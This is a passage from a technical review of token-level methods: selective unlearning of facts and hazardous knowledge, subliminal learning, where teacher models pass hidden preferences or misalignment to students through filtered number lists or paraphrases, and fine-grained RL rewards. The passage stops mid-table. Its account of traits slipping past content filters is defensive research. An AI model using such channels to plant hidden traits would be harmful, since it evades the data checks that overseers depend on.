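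In *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) selected tokens to unlearn by comparing the predictions of two assistant models, for instance one trained on all the data and one trained only on the retain set. If the first gives "Ilsa" a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.01, the large gap marks the name as found only in the forget set. The method then unlearns the selected token together with two tokens on either side, so it operates on short spans.

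*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) gives a token more weight when the model's entropy is higher, meaning that it spreads its probability more widely over possible next tokens. Entropy is higher after "went to", which many names could follow, than after "went", which few words could follow. However, a model may be almost certain of a fact it has memorised well, so the tokens stating that fact could get little weight. Koh and colleagues partly avoid this by scaling the weights within each answer, so that a token only has to be more uncertain than its neighbours.

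In *Unlearning What Matters*, Wu and Zhou (2026) hide the nouns in the question and measure how much the log probability of each answer token changes. Without "Halden Prize", the question no longer identifies the winner, so the probability of "Ilsa" might fall from 0.9 to 0.01, a change of 4.5 in log probability, while the probability of "to" barely changes. They combine this score, weighted 0.7, with entropy, weighted 0.3, and unlearn the top 20% of tokens in each sample.

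The most recent of these methods learns the weights during unlearning. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, start from the conflict between the two goals. They define the conflict of a token i in the forget set as:

κᵢ = min over θ of [R(θ) − R* + ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓ_min]

R is the loss on the retain set, and R* is its lowest possible value. ℓᵢ is the forget loss on token i, and ℓ_min is the lowest value that loss can take. A low conflict κᵢ means some version of the model can suppress the token and still do as well as possible on the retain set. κᵢ should be low for "Ilsa" and high for "to".

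Computing κᵢ would require a full training run for every token. Yüce and colleagues instead train a linear scorer that weights each token based on the model's activations. All weights start at one half. Training alternates between updating the model with fixed weights and updating the scorer with a fixed model. A penalty keeps the average weight near a chosen budget. Yüce and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this procedure finds exactly the right tokens if the two kinds of token separate cleanly and the budget is correct.

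The next table compares each selector with the same or a similar loss applied to whole texts. MUSE is a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books, and RWKU tests knowledge of real public figures. Higher is better except in the first row.

| Method | Test | Measure | Whole text | Selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, ChatGPT labels | TOFU, 5% of authors | Share of utility lost with NPO | 86% | 74% |
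| Wan and colleagues, simple word-sequence models as assistants | MUSE, news | Knowledge kept, originally 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Koh and colleagues | TOFU, 10% of authors | Similarity to a model never trained on them (p-value) | 0.002 | 0.32 |
| Wu and Zhou | TOFU, 10% of authors | Ability to reproduce retained answers, originally 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Yüce and colleagues | RWKU, ten people | Forgetting minus damage, out of 100 | 51.9 | 58.7 |

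Selection helped in every row, but some gains were small, and whole-text methods sometimes did better. On the Harry Potter books, Zhou and colleagues' complete method scored 40.2 on the knowledge it should retain, compared with 52.7 for SimNPO, a variant of NPO that works on whole texts. SimNPO also achieved slightly more forgetting. Each book sample was about 175,000 words, too long for ChatGPT, so DistilBERT produced the labels. Koh and colleagues count a p-value above 0.05 as successful forgetting. In their 7-billion-parameter model, the entropy weights reached only 0.01 when forgetting 10% of the authors. NPO on whole answers reached 0.47, though it reduced utility more (6.3% against 1.8%).

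The learned scorer also needs enough training text. When a 1-billion-parameter model had to unlearn only 1% of the authors in TOFU, unlearning with the scorer got 29.5 out of 100, while DPO on whole answers got 72.2.

Poorly tuned baselines may account for some of the reported gains. Wu and Zhou found RMU weak on TOFU, where it left Llama 2 7B with an extraction strength of only 0.30 on the retained answers. Extraction strength is 1 if the model can reproduce an answer from the question alone, and falls as it needs more of the answer's opening. Token selection raised the figure to 0.43. When Yüce and colleagues tuned RMU on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, extraction strength on the retained answers was 0.99 without any token selection. RMU's overall score of 85.9 was not far below the learned scorer's 91.7. They stress that the choice of layer alone can change RMU's result a great deal. They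 chose layer 4, while Wu and Zhou had used layers 14 to 16.

### Unlearning with correct labels

A disappointing result from a token-level unlearning method could mean that small units don't help, or that the selector chose the wrong tokens. Yüce and colleagues separated these possibilities by replacing the selector's guesses with ground-truth labels of which tokens in each TOFU answer carry the fact. They had a 1-billion-parameter model unlearn 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors.

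They also varied the forget loss. Besides gradient ascent, they used a saturated loss that multiplies log p by p^β, where β is a positive constant:

ℓ(xₜ) = p(xₜ)^β · log p(xₜ)

This loss reaches its lowest value when p = e^(−1/β), which is 0.37 for β = 1 and 0.14 for β = 0.5, so it doesn't reward lowering a token's probability further. The table gives net scores, which are the percentage reduction in forget-set answers minus the percentage loss on the retain set.

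| Tokens unlearned | Gradient ascent | Saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 24.8 | 41.5 |
| Tokens weighted by the learned scorer | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Tokens with ground-truth labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |

With the saturated loss, correct labels raised the score from 41.5 to 86.2. That is a gain of 44.7 points from selecting tokens instead of whole passages when the selector makes no mistakes. The learned scorer achieved 17 points of that gain and missed the other 27.7 because of its errors. It ranked a token that carries the fact above a filler token about 75% of the time, compared with 67% or 68% for the best earlier selectors and 50% for guessing.

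With gradient ascent, perfect labels added only 14.7 points, and the model still scored below the 54.6 it reached with NPO on whole answers. Finding the right words is of limited use if the loss then penalizes them too strongly. *DETER* supports a similar conclusion about pretraining, where changing the operation had a larger effect than changing the unit.

The two choices also interact. Yüce and colleagues changed the saturated loss to update tokens with uncertain scores more gently, and the learned scorer's result rose from 58.5 to 78.1. This recovered most of the performance lost to the scorer's mistakes without improving the scorer itself. The change makes no difference with ground-truth labels, because those are always 0 or 1.

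One whole-answer method, JensUn, scored 82.8, close to the result with correct labels. But it made the model's ordinary writing much more repetitive, and a judge model usually preferred the original model's answers. Yüce and colleagues ran each final evaluation once, so small differences in these scores mean little, but a gap of 45 points is hard to attribute to chance.

### The signal-to-noise argument

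Wu and Zhou offer a mathematical reason why selection should help. Let gₜ be the gradient of the forget loss at token t. Whole-text unlearning moves the model along the sum of all the gₜ, and selection moves it along a weighted sum:

ĝ = Σₜ zₜ · gₜ

They suppose that a limited set of directions in parameter space removes the targeted knowledge, and that movement in any other direction only disturbs the model. If P is the projection onto the useful directions, then:

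signal-to-noise ratio = ‖P ĝ‖² / ‖(I − P) ĝ‖²

If K of the T tokens carry the knowledge, dropping the others keeps the whole signal and leaves noise from only K tokens. This improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of roughly T/K, which is 5 if a fifth of the tokens matter.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that, on average, the gradient of a knowledge-bearing token lies entirely within the useful directions and the gradient of every other token lies entirely outside them. If that were true, a small step that unlearns only the unwanted words would leave the loss on the filler words unchanged. But when Zhou and colleagues applied NPO only to the words ChatGPT had marked, the loss on the filler words rose. To stop the damage, they had to train the model on the general words in the same answers. They also replaced NPO with a loss that lowers the unwanted word's own score,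 whereas NPO can make a word less likely by raising the scores of all the others.

The assumption that few tokens matter holds up better on TOFU. Wu and Zhou varied the share of tokens they unlearned and found that 20% worked best. At 10%, some of the knowledge remained, and at 60%, the results approached those of unlearning whole answers. But TOFU answers are single sentences about one fact. In the strongly medical documents that Glarou and Jaggi used, about 73% of tokens were medical. If all those tokens mattered, T/K would be only 1.4.

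Pal and colleagues tested the idea on hazardous biology papers. They had a language model pick out the keywords, deleted the rest of the text, and applied RMU to the keywords alone. This produced most of the drop in accuracy on WMDP's biology questions that the full text did. When asked to continue a passage on the subject, however, the unlearned model wrote little except "were" and "and". The forget set had contained almost no common words, so leaving them out doesn't guarantee that the model can still use them.

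The drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that the knowledge lies in the keywords. Pal and colleagues found that a random 5% of the papers worked as well as all of them if training ran longer. Accuracy fell from 64.7% to 28.0% with the small sample and to 30.5% with the full set. They suspect that the papers overlap heavily and that the benchmark is too easy.

### Facts with key words and skills without them

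The most serious objection to this evidence is that the benchmarks mostly test whether a model has forgotten facts, which suits methods that look for a few important words. TOFU consists of short invented facts, such as an author's genre or a parent's profession, and the answer is usually a word or two. A survey in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists several newer benchmarks, but most of them also test facts. RWKU covers real people, FaithUn covers 200 famous entities, and GONE covers facts arranged in a graph.

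A passage on planning an experiment, by contrast, might teach the reader to change one condition at a time, run a control alongside, and repeat any surprising result before building on it. Every word is common, and the useful content lies in the order and combination of the steps. Hiding the nouns in a question would reveal little about which tokens matter, and two assistant models might differ only slightly on each of many tokens.

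The conflict criterion has a more basic problem with skills, because it protects any token that the model can't forget without harming the retain set. Advice on running controls helps with harmless science as much as with dangerous science, so the scorer would tend to classify it as structure to preserve. That may be the right decision for a developer who wants to keep the model useful, but it leaves the skill in place.

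Some researchers acknowledge this limit. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) breaks knowledge into simple statements of fact and says that these may not easily capture procedures. Zhou and colleagues describe their work as suppressing particular word sequences, and treat removing hazardous knowledge, as in WMDP, as a separate line of research.

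The results on WMDP support the objection in part. Wu and Zhou applied hard selection, which ignores all tokens outside the top 20%, to four unlearning methods in two models. Biology accuracy, which unlearning is meant to reduce, was only 0.1 to 2.1 percentage points lower than with whole-text unlearning. The benefit to general knowledge was larger, with MMLU scores 0.6 to 4.8 points higher. On TOFU, by contrast, selection roughly halved how much of the forgotten answers Llama 2 could still reproduce under three of the four methods. For hazardous subjects, the main benefit of selection seems to be that the model loses less general knowledge.

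Koh and colleagues compared methods on WMDP at the point where each had reduced MMLU accuracy from 45% to about 35%. Biology accuracy was 39.8% with gradient ascent on all tokens and 36.5% with entropy weights. A simple rule that unlearned only named entities also reached 36.5%, and did slightly better on the cybersecurity questions. WMDP is an imperfect test of skills because its multiple-choice questions don't require the model to plan or carry out anything.

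RWKU is a somewhat harder test than TOFU because the forget set consists of paragraphs, while the test uses separate questions about the people in them. Yüce and colleagues' method still ranked first there, but it damaged 22.7% of the performance it should have kept, compared with 3.5% on TOFU. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) also points out that real facts are connected, so a model may work out a deleted fact from others it still knows. Unlearning the words of one sentence does not prevent this.

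### Rephrased questions and relearning

A model may retain a fact even after it loses the exact wording of an answer. Yüce and colleagues therefore asked each question in several ways and counted the worst result. They also repeated the questions with question-answer pairs from the retain set in the prompt, which can bring back suppressed information. They adapted this protocol from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which introduced JensUn.

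Their method held up well under these tests on TOFU. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it lowered the worst-case score on the forgotten authors from 99.5% to 4.8%, compared with 12.8% for RMU and 51.7% for NPO, both applied to whole answers. On RWKU, the learned weights lowered the worst-case score from 84.8% to 15.8%.

Other token methods did worse than simpler tests had suggested. One that unlearns only nouns nearly matched the learned scorer when measured by exact reproduction of the answers (0.712 against 0.717). With rephrased questions and a judge model, its net score was 35.4, less than half the scorer's 78.1. Exact reproduction is a poor measure because a single changed word near the end of an answer can make the model appear to have forgotten all of it.

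Unlike these tests, a fine-tuning attack changes the model's parameters. It trains the unlearned model on part of the forget set to see whether the rest comes back. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) did this with a random 10% of the forget set. Of the methods it tested, NPO allowed the least recovery. RMU rebounded more sharply under ordinary updates, and it had also recovered quickly in the pretraining experiments described earlier. *Unlearning That Lasts* fine-tuned on facts unrelated to the forget set, which still raised the worst-case score of an NPO variant designed to resist such recovery to 58%. JensUn resisted better. After retraining on two of five forgotten topics, it answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three.

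These experiments all unlearned whole texts, and Wu and Zhou say they did not test relearning for their token method. They warn that concentrating on a few tokens could leave traces for an attacker to exploit. Words that receive no forget loss stay in the context and keep their old probabilities, so they might help the model relearn what used to come next.

Pal and colleagues provide indirect evidence for that worry, although they reduced the number of documents instead of the number of tokens. They used NPO to unlearn hazardous biology from small samples of the forget set, which at first seemed to work as well as the full set. When they then fine-tuned the models on up to 600 school maths problems, the hazardous knowledge partly returned, faster and further in models that had unlearned from less text. Comparing selected tokens with whole passages in the same way would show whether unlearning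 only selected tokens is also easier to reverse.

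## Hidden traits carried by a small share of tokens

Most of the filters described so far rely on a link between what a text says and what a model learns from it. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a language model (the teacher) a system prompt saying that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that broke a strict numbers-only format. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model (the student), without the owl prompt, on the remaining answers. According to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, students trained this way chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

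The effect also appeared when the trait was a preference for other animals or for trees, and when the training data was code or written reasoning instead of numbers. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

### Why filtering for meaning fails

Cloud, Le and colleagues looked for the trait by prompting language models to classify the data, putting examples from the data in a model's context to see whether the model would pick up the trait, and reading many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

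Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, which give a reader more to work with than numbers do. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved dolphins, and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model scored each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. A student trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the prompt. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and 2 to 4 points for three other animals, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

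The dolphin-loving teacher then paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins. Its student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often, so a filter that kept only text hostile to dolphins would have let through the data that gave the student this preference. Gisler and colleagues can't fully rule out small differences in meaning between the two sets of paraphrases, but a second judge found softened insults in fewer than 0.5% of the samples.

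Cloud, Le and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why the content matters so little. A simplified version of the argument uses a squared-error loss. Suppose the student starts with parameters θ₀, and the teacher has parameters θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. For any input x, let J(x) describe how the model's outputs respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's parameters by η J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is:

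Δᵀ · η J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = η ‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, whether x is a question about owls or a list of numbers. The argument holds only if both models have the same J(x), which is why they must share a starting point. With two different J matrices, the product is no longer a square and can have either sign.

The owl teacher differs from its student only in its prompt, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) found that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activations. Training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar vector. Cancelling the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of the trait. When the vector was removed from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

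### Divergence tokens

The student in these experiments receives only the tokens the teacher chose, and not the probabilities behind each choice. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, asked which of those tokens carry the trait. They compared the owl teacher with teachers that had been given other favourite animals. On the same text, the teachers mostly agreed about the next token. The researchers call the positions where they would predict different tokens divergence tokens. For an owl teacher and a cat teacher, position t is a divergence token if:

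argmax p_owl(· | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ≠ argmax p_cat(· | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here argmax picks out the most probable next token. The invented probabilities below show how this can happen in a list of numbers.

| Text so far | Owl teacher | Cat teacher | Divergence token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "654, 823" | comma 0.98 | comma 0.98 | No |
| "654, 823, " | "5" 0.14, "4" 0.12 | "4" 0.14, "5" 0.12 | Yes |

The format determines the first choice, so the prompt has no effect on it. In the second, several digits are about equally good, so a slight influence from the prompt determines which one is chosen. One such choice reveals almost nothing, but a training set contains many thousands, all influenced by the same prompt.

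Divergence tokens made up about 5% to 18% of the data. When Schrodi and colleagues computed the loss only on these tokens, the student still acquired the trait. When they computed it only on the remaining tokens, little or nothing transferred. According to the abstract of *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, masking the divergence tokens removes most of the transfer.

Masking works here even though the masked tokens stay in the student's context. In the experiments on medical text and toxic posts, a model still learned a lot from masked tokens because they helped it predict later ones. An arbitrary digit presumably does little to help predict the digits after it, so the student learns the trait mainly by being trained to make the teacher's choices.

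The trait also transferred without the numbers thought to be tied to the word "owl" inside the model. This counts against the explanation that raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other. Transfer still occurred when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, which counts against the explanation that a large sample of the teacher's output gradually reveals its exact probabilities.

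*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) extends the test to a meaningless bias, a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The preference passed from teacher to student in seven of eight models, though the shift ranged from under 0.2 percentage points to about 10. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, masking the divergence tokens cut the shift by a factor of four. The remaining shift was within the noise, so masking may have removed the whole effect.

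### The dispute over low-rank training

Much of this research uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀, the fine-tuned matrix is:

W = W₀ + (α / r) · BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. The constant α scales the change. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

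Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained student models at many LoRA ranks on 10,000 examples each. Transfer was weak at the lowest ranks, peaked in the middle and fell at high ranks. The peak was at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. They found no transfer with full fine-tuning, and neither did Blank and colleagues. If this held in general, a developer could avoid the problem by not using LoRA.

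Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They point out that Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one in this set-up. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak with the shared rate, but when they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared. Transfer was then strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose.

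They also varied the amount of data. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 examples, the trait transferred strongly at every rank they tested and under full fine-tuning. Repeating 10,000 examples 40 times strengthened the trait in high-rank students much less than adding new examples did. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many adjustable parameters can memorise a small dataset, but that learning the teacher's overall tendency is simpler when the dataset is large.

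| Experiment | Source of the teacher's trait | Number of examples | Result with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | System prompt | 10,000 | No transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | System prompt | 10,000 | No transfer |
| Feng and colleagues, smaller set | System prompt | 25,800 | 3%, against 87% at rank 1 |
| Feng and colleagues, larger set | System prompt | 500,000 | Strong transfer |
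| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steering vector | 10,000 | Transfer |

The last row comes from *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026), which gave the teacher its trait by adding a trained vector to its activations. This produces a stronger signal than a prompt does, and full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples was enough to pass the trait to the student.

The results in the table are compatible, since the failures came from small datasets and prompted teachers. The successes show that subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA, but full fine-tuning can need far more data or fail altogether. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a fully fine-tuned student acquired a preference for dogs only with a million examples. Fully fine-tuned students also never learned a hidden rule to answer in French when a question contained a female name, although LoRA students learned it from the same teacher. It is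 less clear how often subliminal learning would occur in ordinary training, because Feng and colleagues report each student at the learning rate that gave the most transfer. When they instead chose the rate at which the student best predicted new number sequences, as a developer might, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low LoRA ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank.

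Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often depends on context, which the reply does not refute. One student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that prompt was present and 12.9% when it was absent, compared with 8.9% before training. A developer who tests a student under one prompt, or tests only a small sample of the data, could therefore miss a trait that appears under another prompt or in a larger training run.

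### Finding the tokens by comparing teachers

In the number experiments, intervening on individual tokens was an effective way to remove the trait. No classifier that judges content could have found the right tokens, because a "5" that carries the trait looks like any other "5". Finding them requires running differently prompted teachers over the same text and comparing their predictions. TOSS used a related comparison between two models to score unsafe tokens, but many of those tokens were also recognisable as unsafe from their content.

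Choosing which tokens to mask by their meaning can fail completely. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes an experiment by Tamas Madl in which masking the loss on the target word itself left the preference intact.

The comparison also works on larger units, at least in some models. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored whole responses by how much more probable the trait prompt made them than neutral prompts did:

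G(r) = log p(r | trait prompt) − average of log p(r | neutral prompt)

The researchers scored each response by summing its tokens' scores and dividing by its length, then sorted the responses into six groups of 10,000 and trained a student on each group. With Qwen, the student trained on the highest-scoring group had the strongest preference for owls, and the preference was much weaker in the other students. With Llama, only the top group produced a noticeably stronger preference. A developer could remove the highest-scoring responses entirely, though nobody has compared this with masking divergence tokens when both methods remove the same amount of data.

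Finding divergence tokens requires access to the teacher. The student's original model can compute the score G without the teacher, but this requires a prompt that expresses the suspected trait. Someone who downloads a dataset of unknown origin may have neither the teacher nor any idea which trait to look for. Masking would also be harder when the developer wants the student to learn from the teacher. A teacher trained to be good at mathematics will differ from other models on the tokens that show its skill, and a mask based on disagreement would remove those too.

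A developer who knows the trait can restrain the model during training instead of editing the data. Liu and colleagues measured how far the student had moved in the direction of the trait and added a penalty when it moved too far. In Qwen, this lowered the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7% and misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. General-purpose restraints, however, can strengthen the trait. When Feng and colleagues penalised large changes to a high-rank adapter's parameters, the student acquired the trait much more strongly.

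### Changing the teacher's base model

If the signal consists of quirks specific to one model, a developer can avoid it by generating the data with a different model from the one the student is based on. This applies to the whole dataset and requires no labels. Cloud, Le and colleagues found that numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano passed on an animal preference to a student based on the same model but not to one based on Qwen2.5.

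Liu and colleagues ran a more demanding test with three model families. Each teacher wrote 40,000 number sequences, and each student trained on the 10,000 with the highest G under its own original model. This selection should favour transfer. The table shows the share of answers that showed the trait.

| Student | Owls, teacher with the same base | Owls, two other teachers | Misaligned, teacher with the same base | Misaligned, two other teachers |
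|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% and 2.1% | 45.2% | 0.4% and 0.0% |
| Llama | 6.8% | 1.0% and 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% and 0.8% |
| Gemma | 29.3% | 2.1% and 1.5% | 8.2% | 0.2% and 0.4% |

Qwen and Llama chose owls about 1% of the time before training. Compared with that baseline, changing the teacher removed nearly all of the effect. The misalignment results for Llama don't show whether changing the teacher matters, because even a teacher with the same base model had no clear effect.

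Blank and colleagues suggest that the transfer depends on arbitrary connections inside the model. Adding a model's own trait vector made that model better at predicting numbers from a teacher with the same base and trait. But when they added the corresponding vector to OLMo, which belongs to another family, it became worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also supports this explanation. Adding noise to the model's parameters strengthened the transfer, although noise should have weakened a signal based on learned meanings.

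The teacher and student must have different origins, and models with different names may share one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. With enough data, a trait can also partly transfer between model families. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. The student then named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data did so in 57% to 80% of its answers.

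Less drastic changes to the data may also help. Schrodi and colleagues found that mixing numbers from Qwen and Gemma teachers that shared a trait usually suppressed its transfer, as did rewording the prompts that came before the numbers. Gisler and colleagues produced the dolphin effect with a different kind of rewording, in which a biased teacher paraphrased the training text.

### Ordinary text that carries a trait between families

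Changing the base model is less reliable when the teacher writes ordinary prose. Draganov and colleagues introduced phantom transfer in 2026. In this method, a teacher with a hidden preference, such as one for Catholicism, answers everyday instructions. Word filters and a language model told what the preference is then remove every answer that seems to refer to it. Jürß and Liò report that the remaining answers still pass on the preference between model families such as Gemma and GPT. The faithful paraphrases are a stricter case because their meaning is fixed in advance, but Gisler and colleagues tested them only between copies of one model.

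The filters seem to miss traces of meaning in the free-form answers. Feng and colleagues listed words that hint at Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found such words in about 1 in 200 answers. A newer judge model rejected about half of the sampled answers that contained one, compared with 2% of the rest. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with the newer judge, rank-1 students named Catholicism about half as often. Better filtering therefore helps with this kind of data, but it didn't remove the effect.

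Jürß and Liò found these traces by examining the dataset as a whole. They converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, subtracted the vector of a clean model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences over the dataset. Then they looked for the topics closest to that average. For one dataset with a hidden preference for Catholicism, the nearest words included "compassion", "dignity" and "religion". The method can work even if no single answer looks suspicious, because a bias too slight to notice in one answer becomes detectable in the average of thousands.

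When the researchers had a clean version of the teacher for comparison, a word related to the hidden preference was among the 20 closest in 97% of cases, with false alarms in 7%. When they used other models for comparison, the best version of the method detected the preference in 57% of cases, with false alarms in 11%. The method tends to find the general topic rather than the exact target, and it doesn't show whether the data favour or oppose it. Jürß and Liò tested only datasets in which every answer came from a biased teacher, so a smaller share of such answers might be harder to detect.

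## Rewarding whole responses, sentences, spans or reasoning steps

Most of the methods so far change how a model learns from existing text. Reinforcement learning instead rewards text that the model writes itself. A single reward for a whole response doesn't identify which part was good or bad. The problem of dividing the reward among the tokens is called credit assignment.

### How one score reaches every token

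Suppose a model answers a prompt x with the tokens y₁ to y_T. A policy-gradient update, the usual kind in reinforcement learning, changes the parameters roughly in proportion to:

Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Aₜ is the token's advantage, which replaces the weight wₜ in the weighted loss. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely.

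The standard method places the whole reward R on the last token and gives every other token a reward of 0. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, also trains a value model, whose output Vₜ predicts the reward still to come at position t. Leaving out discounting and a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, the advantage is:

Aₜ = (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T) − Vₜ

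With a single final reward, the sum in brackets equals R at every position. If a response scores badly because of one insult in its third sentence, the polite opening gets the same low score as the insult, and only the value model can separate them. A newer algorithm, GRPO, has no value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token in that response. Polite openings also occur in good responses, so the undeserved penalties tend to cancel out, but this takes many samples.

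A developer who scores segments puts a reward at the end of each one, so a token gets credit only for its own segment and the segments after it.

### Sentence rewards with the same total

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, ran an early test of this idea, which they called Fine-Grained RLHF. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained GPT-2 large to write less toxic text, with the Perspective API as the source of the reward. One version received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole response. The other received a reward after every sentence:

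reward for sentence j = toxicity before sentence j − toxicity after sentence j

The table below uses an invented four-sentence response whose toxicity after each sentence is 0.05, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.62. The last two columns show the sum of the rewards from each sentence onwards, before subtracting the value model's prediction.

| Sentence | Toxicity so far | Sentence reward | Credit with one final reward, minus 1 | Credit with sentence rewards |
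|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.62 | −0.57 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.55 | −0.62 | −0.57 |
| 4 | 0.62 | −0.02 | −0.62 | −0.02 |

The four sentence rewards add up to −0.62. The single reward would be 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, which is the same total plus 1. Adding the same constant to every response's reward doesn't change how the responses rank, so the two schemes differ only in where they assign credit. With sentence rewards, the fourth sentence is no longer penalized for the third. The harmless second sentence still is, because it comes before the third, and the value model has to correct for that.

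On RealToxicityPrompts, Wu and colleagues took the most toxic of four continuations for each prompt and averaged the scores. The average was 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 with one reward for the whole response and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Perplexity, measured with a larger model as a check on fluency, was 9.58, 11.75 and 9.77 respectively. Toxicity also fell faster with sentence rewards. The sentence rewards add up to the equivalent of the single reward, so both versions have the same ideal solution, and the gain presumably comes from learning more from each sample. The responses had at most 48 tokens, so even a few well-placed rewards made a large difference. But the researchers used the same classifier for training and testing, so some of the improvement may be specific to it.

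### Units that annotators can agree on

No ready-made classifier existed for a second task, answering questions from supplied passages. Wu and colleagues paid workers to mark errors in a small model's answers, and had two workers mark each of 300 answers to measure agreement. The workers seldom chose exactly the same boundaries for an error, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false or unverifiable claim, and on whether a sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Missing information has no position in the text, so that label could only apply to the whole answer.

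The researchers therefore used a different unit for each type of error and trained a separate reward model for each type. They also trained an ordinary reward model on the same workers' overall preferences between pairs of answers.

| What the reward model judges | Unit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Sub-sentence | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 77.8% |
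| Missing information | Whole answer, compared in pairs | 70.9% |
| Overall preference | Whole answer, compared in pairs | 57.2% |

The overall preference model was weak at picking the better answer in a pair, given that guessing would be right half the time. Marking errors took workers about six minutes per question, no longer than comparing answers.

After reinforcement learning, the model trained with the three specific rewards made fewer errors of every type than the model trained on overall preferences. Annotators preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, and the rest were ties. Unlike the toxicity experiment, this one changed the quality of the labels as well as where credit was placed. Two of the rows above concern whole answers, and asking a more specific question alone raised accuracy by almost 14 points.

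The separate rewards also conflicted with each other. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality reward, the model answered briefly without consulting the passages, and the share of its sentences that the reward model judged factually sound fell from 82.5% to 64.0%. A developer who splits a reward by type of error therefore has to choose the weights carefully.

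### Spans against single tokens

Language models can label much smaller units than people can reliably agree on. In *TEXT2GRAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a critique of each response and then quote the good and poor spans that the critique referred to. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do the same and used its labels as rewards. Each token received +1 in a good span, −1 in a poor span and 0 elsewhere.

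They compared this with labelling tokens one by one, and with other ways of using the spans. The task was summarising Reddit posts, scored with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human summary from 0 to 1.

| Reward | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.195 |
| A label for each token | 0.196 |
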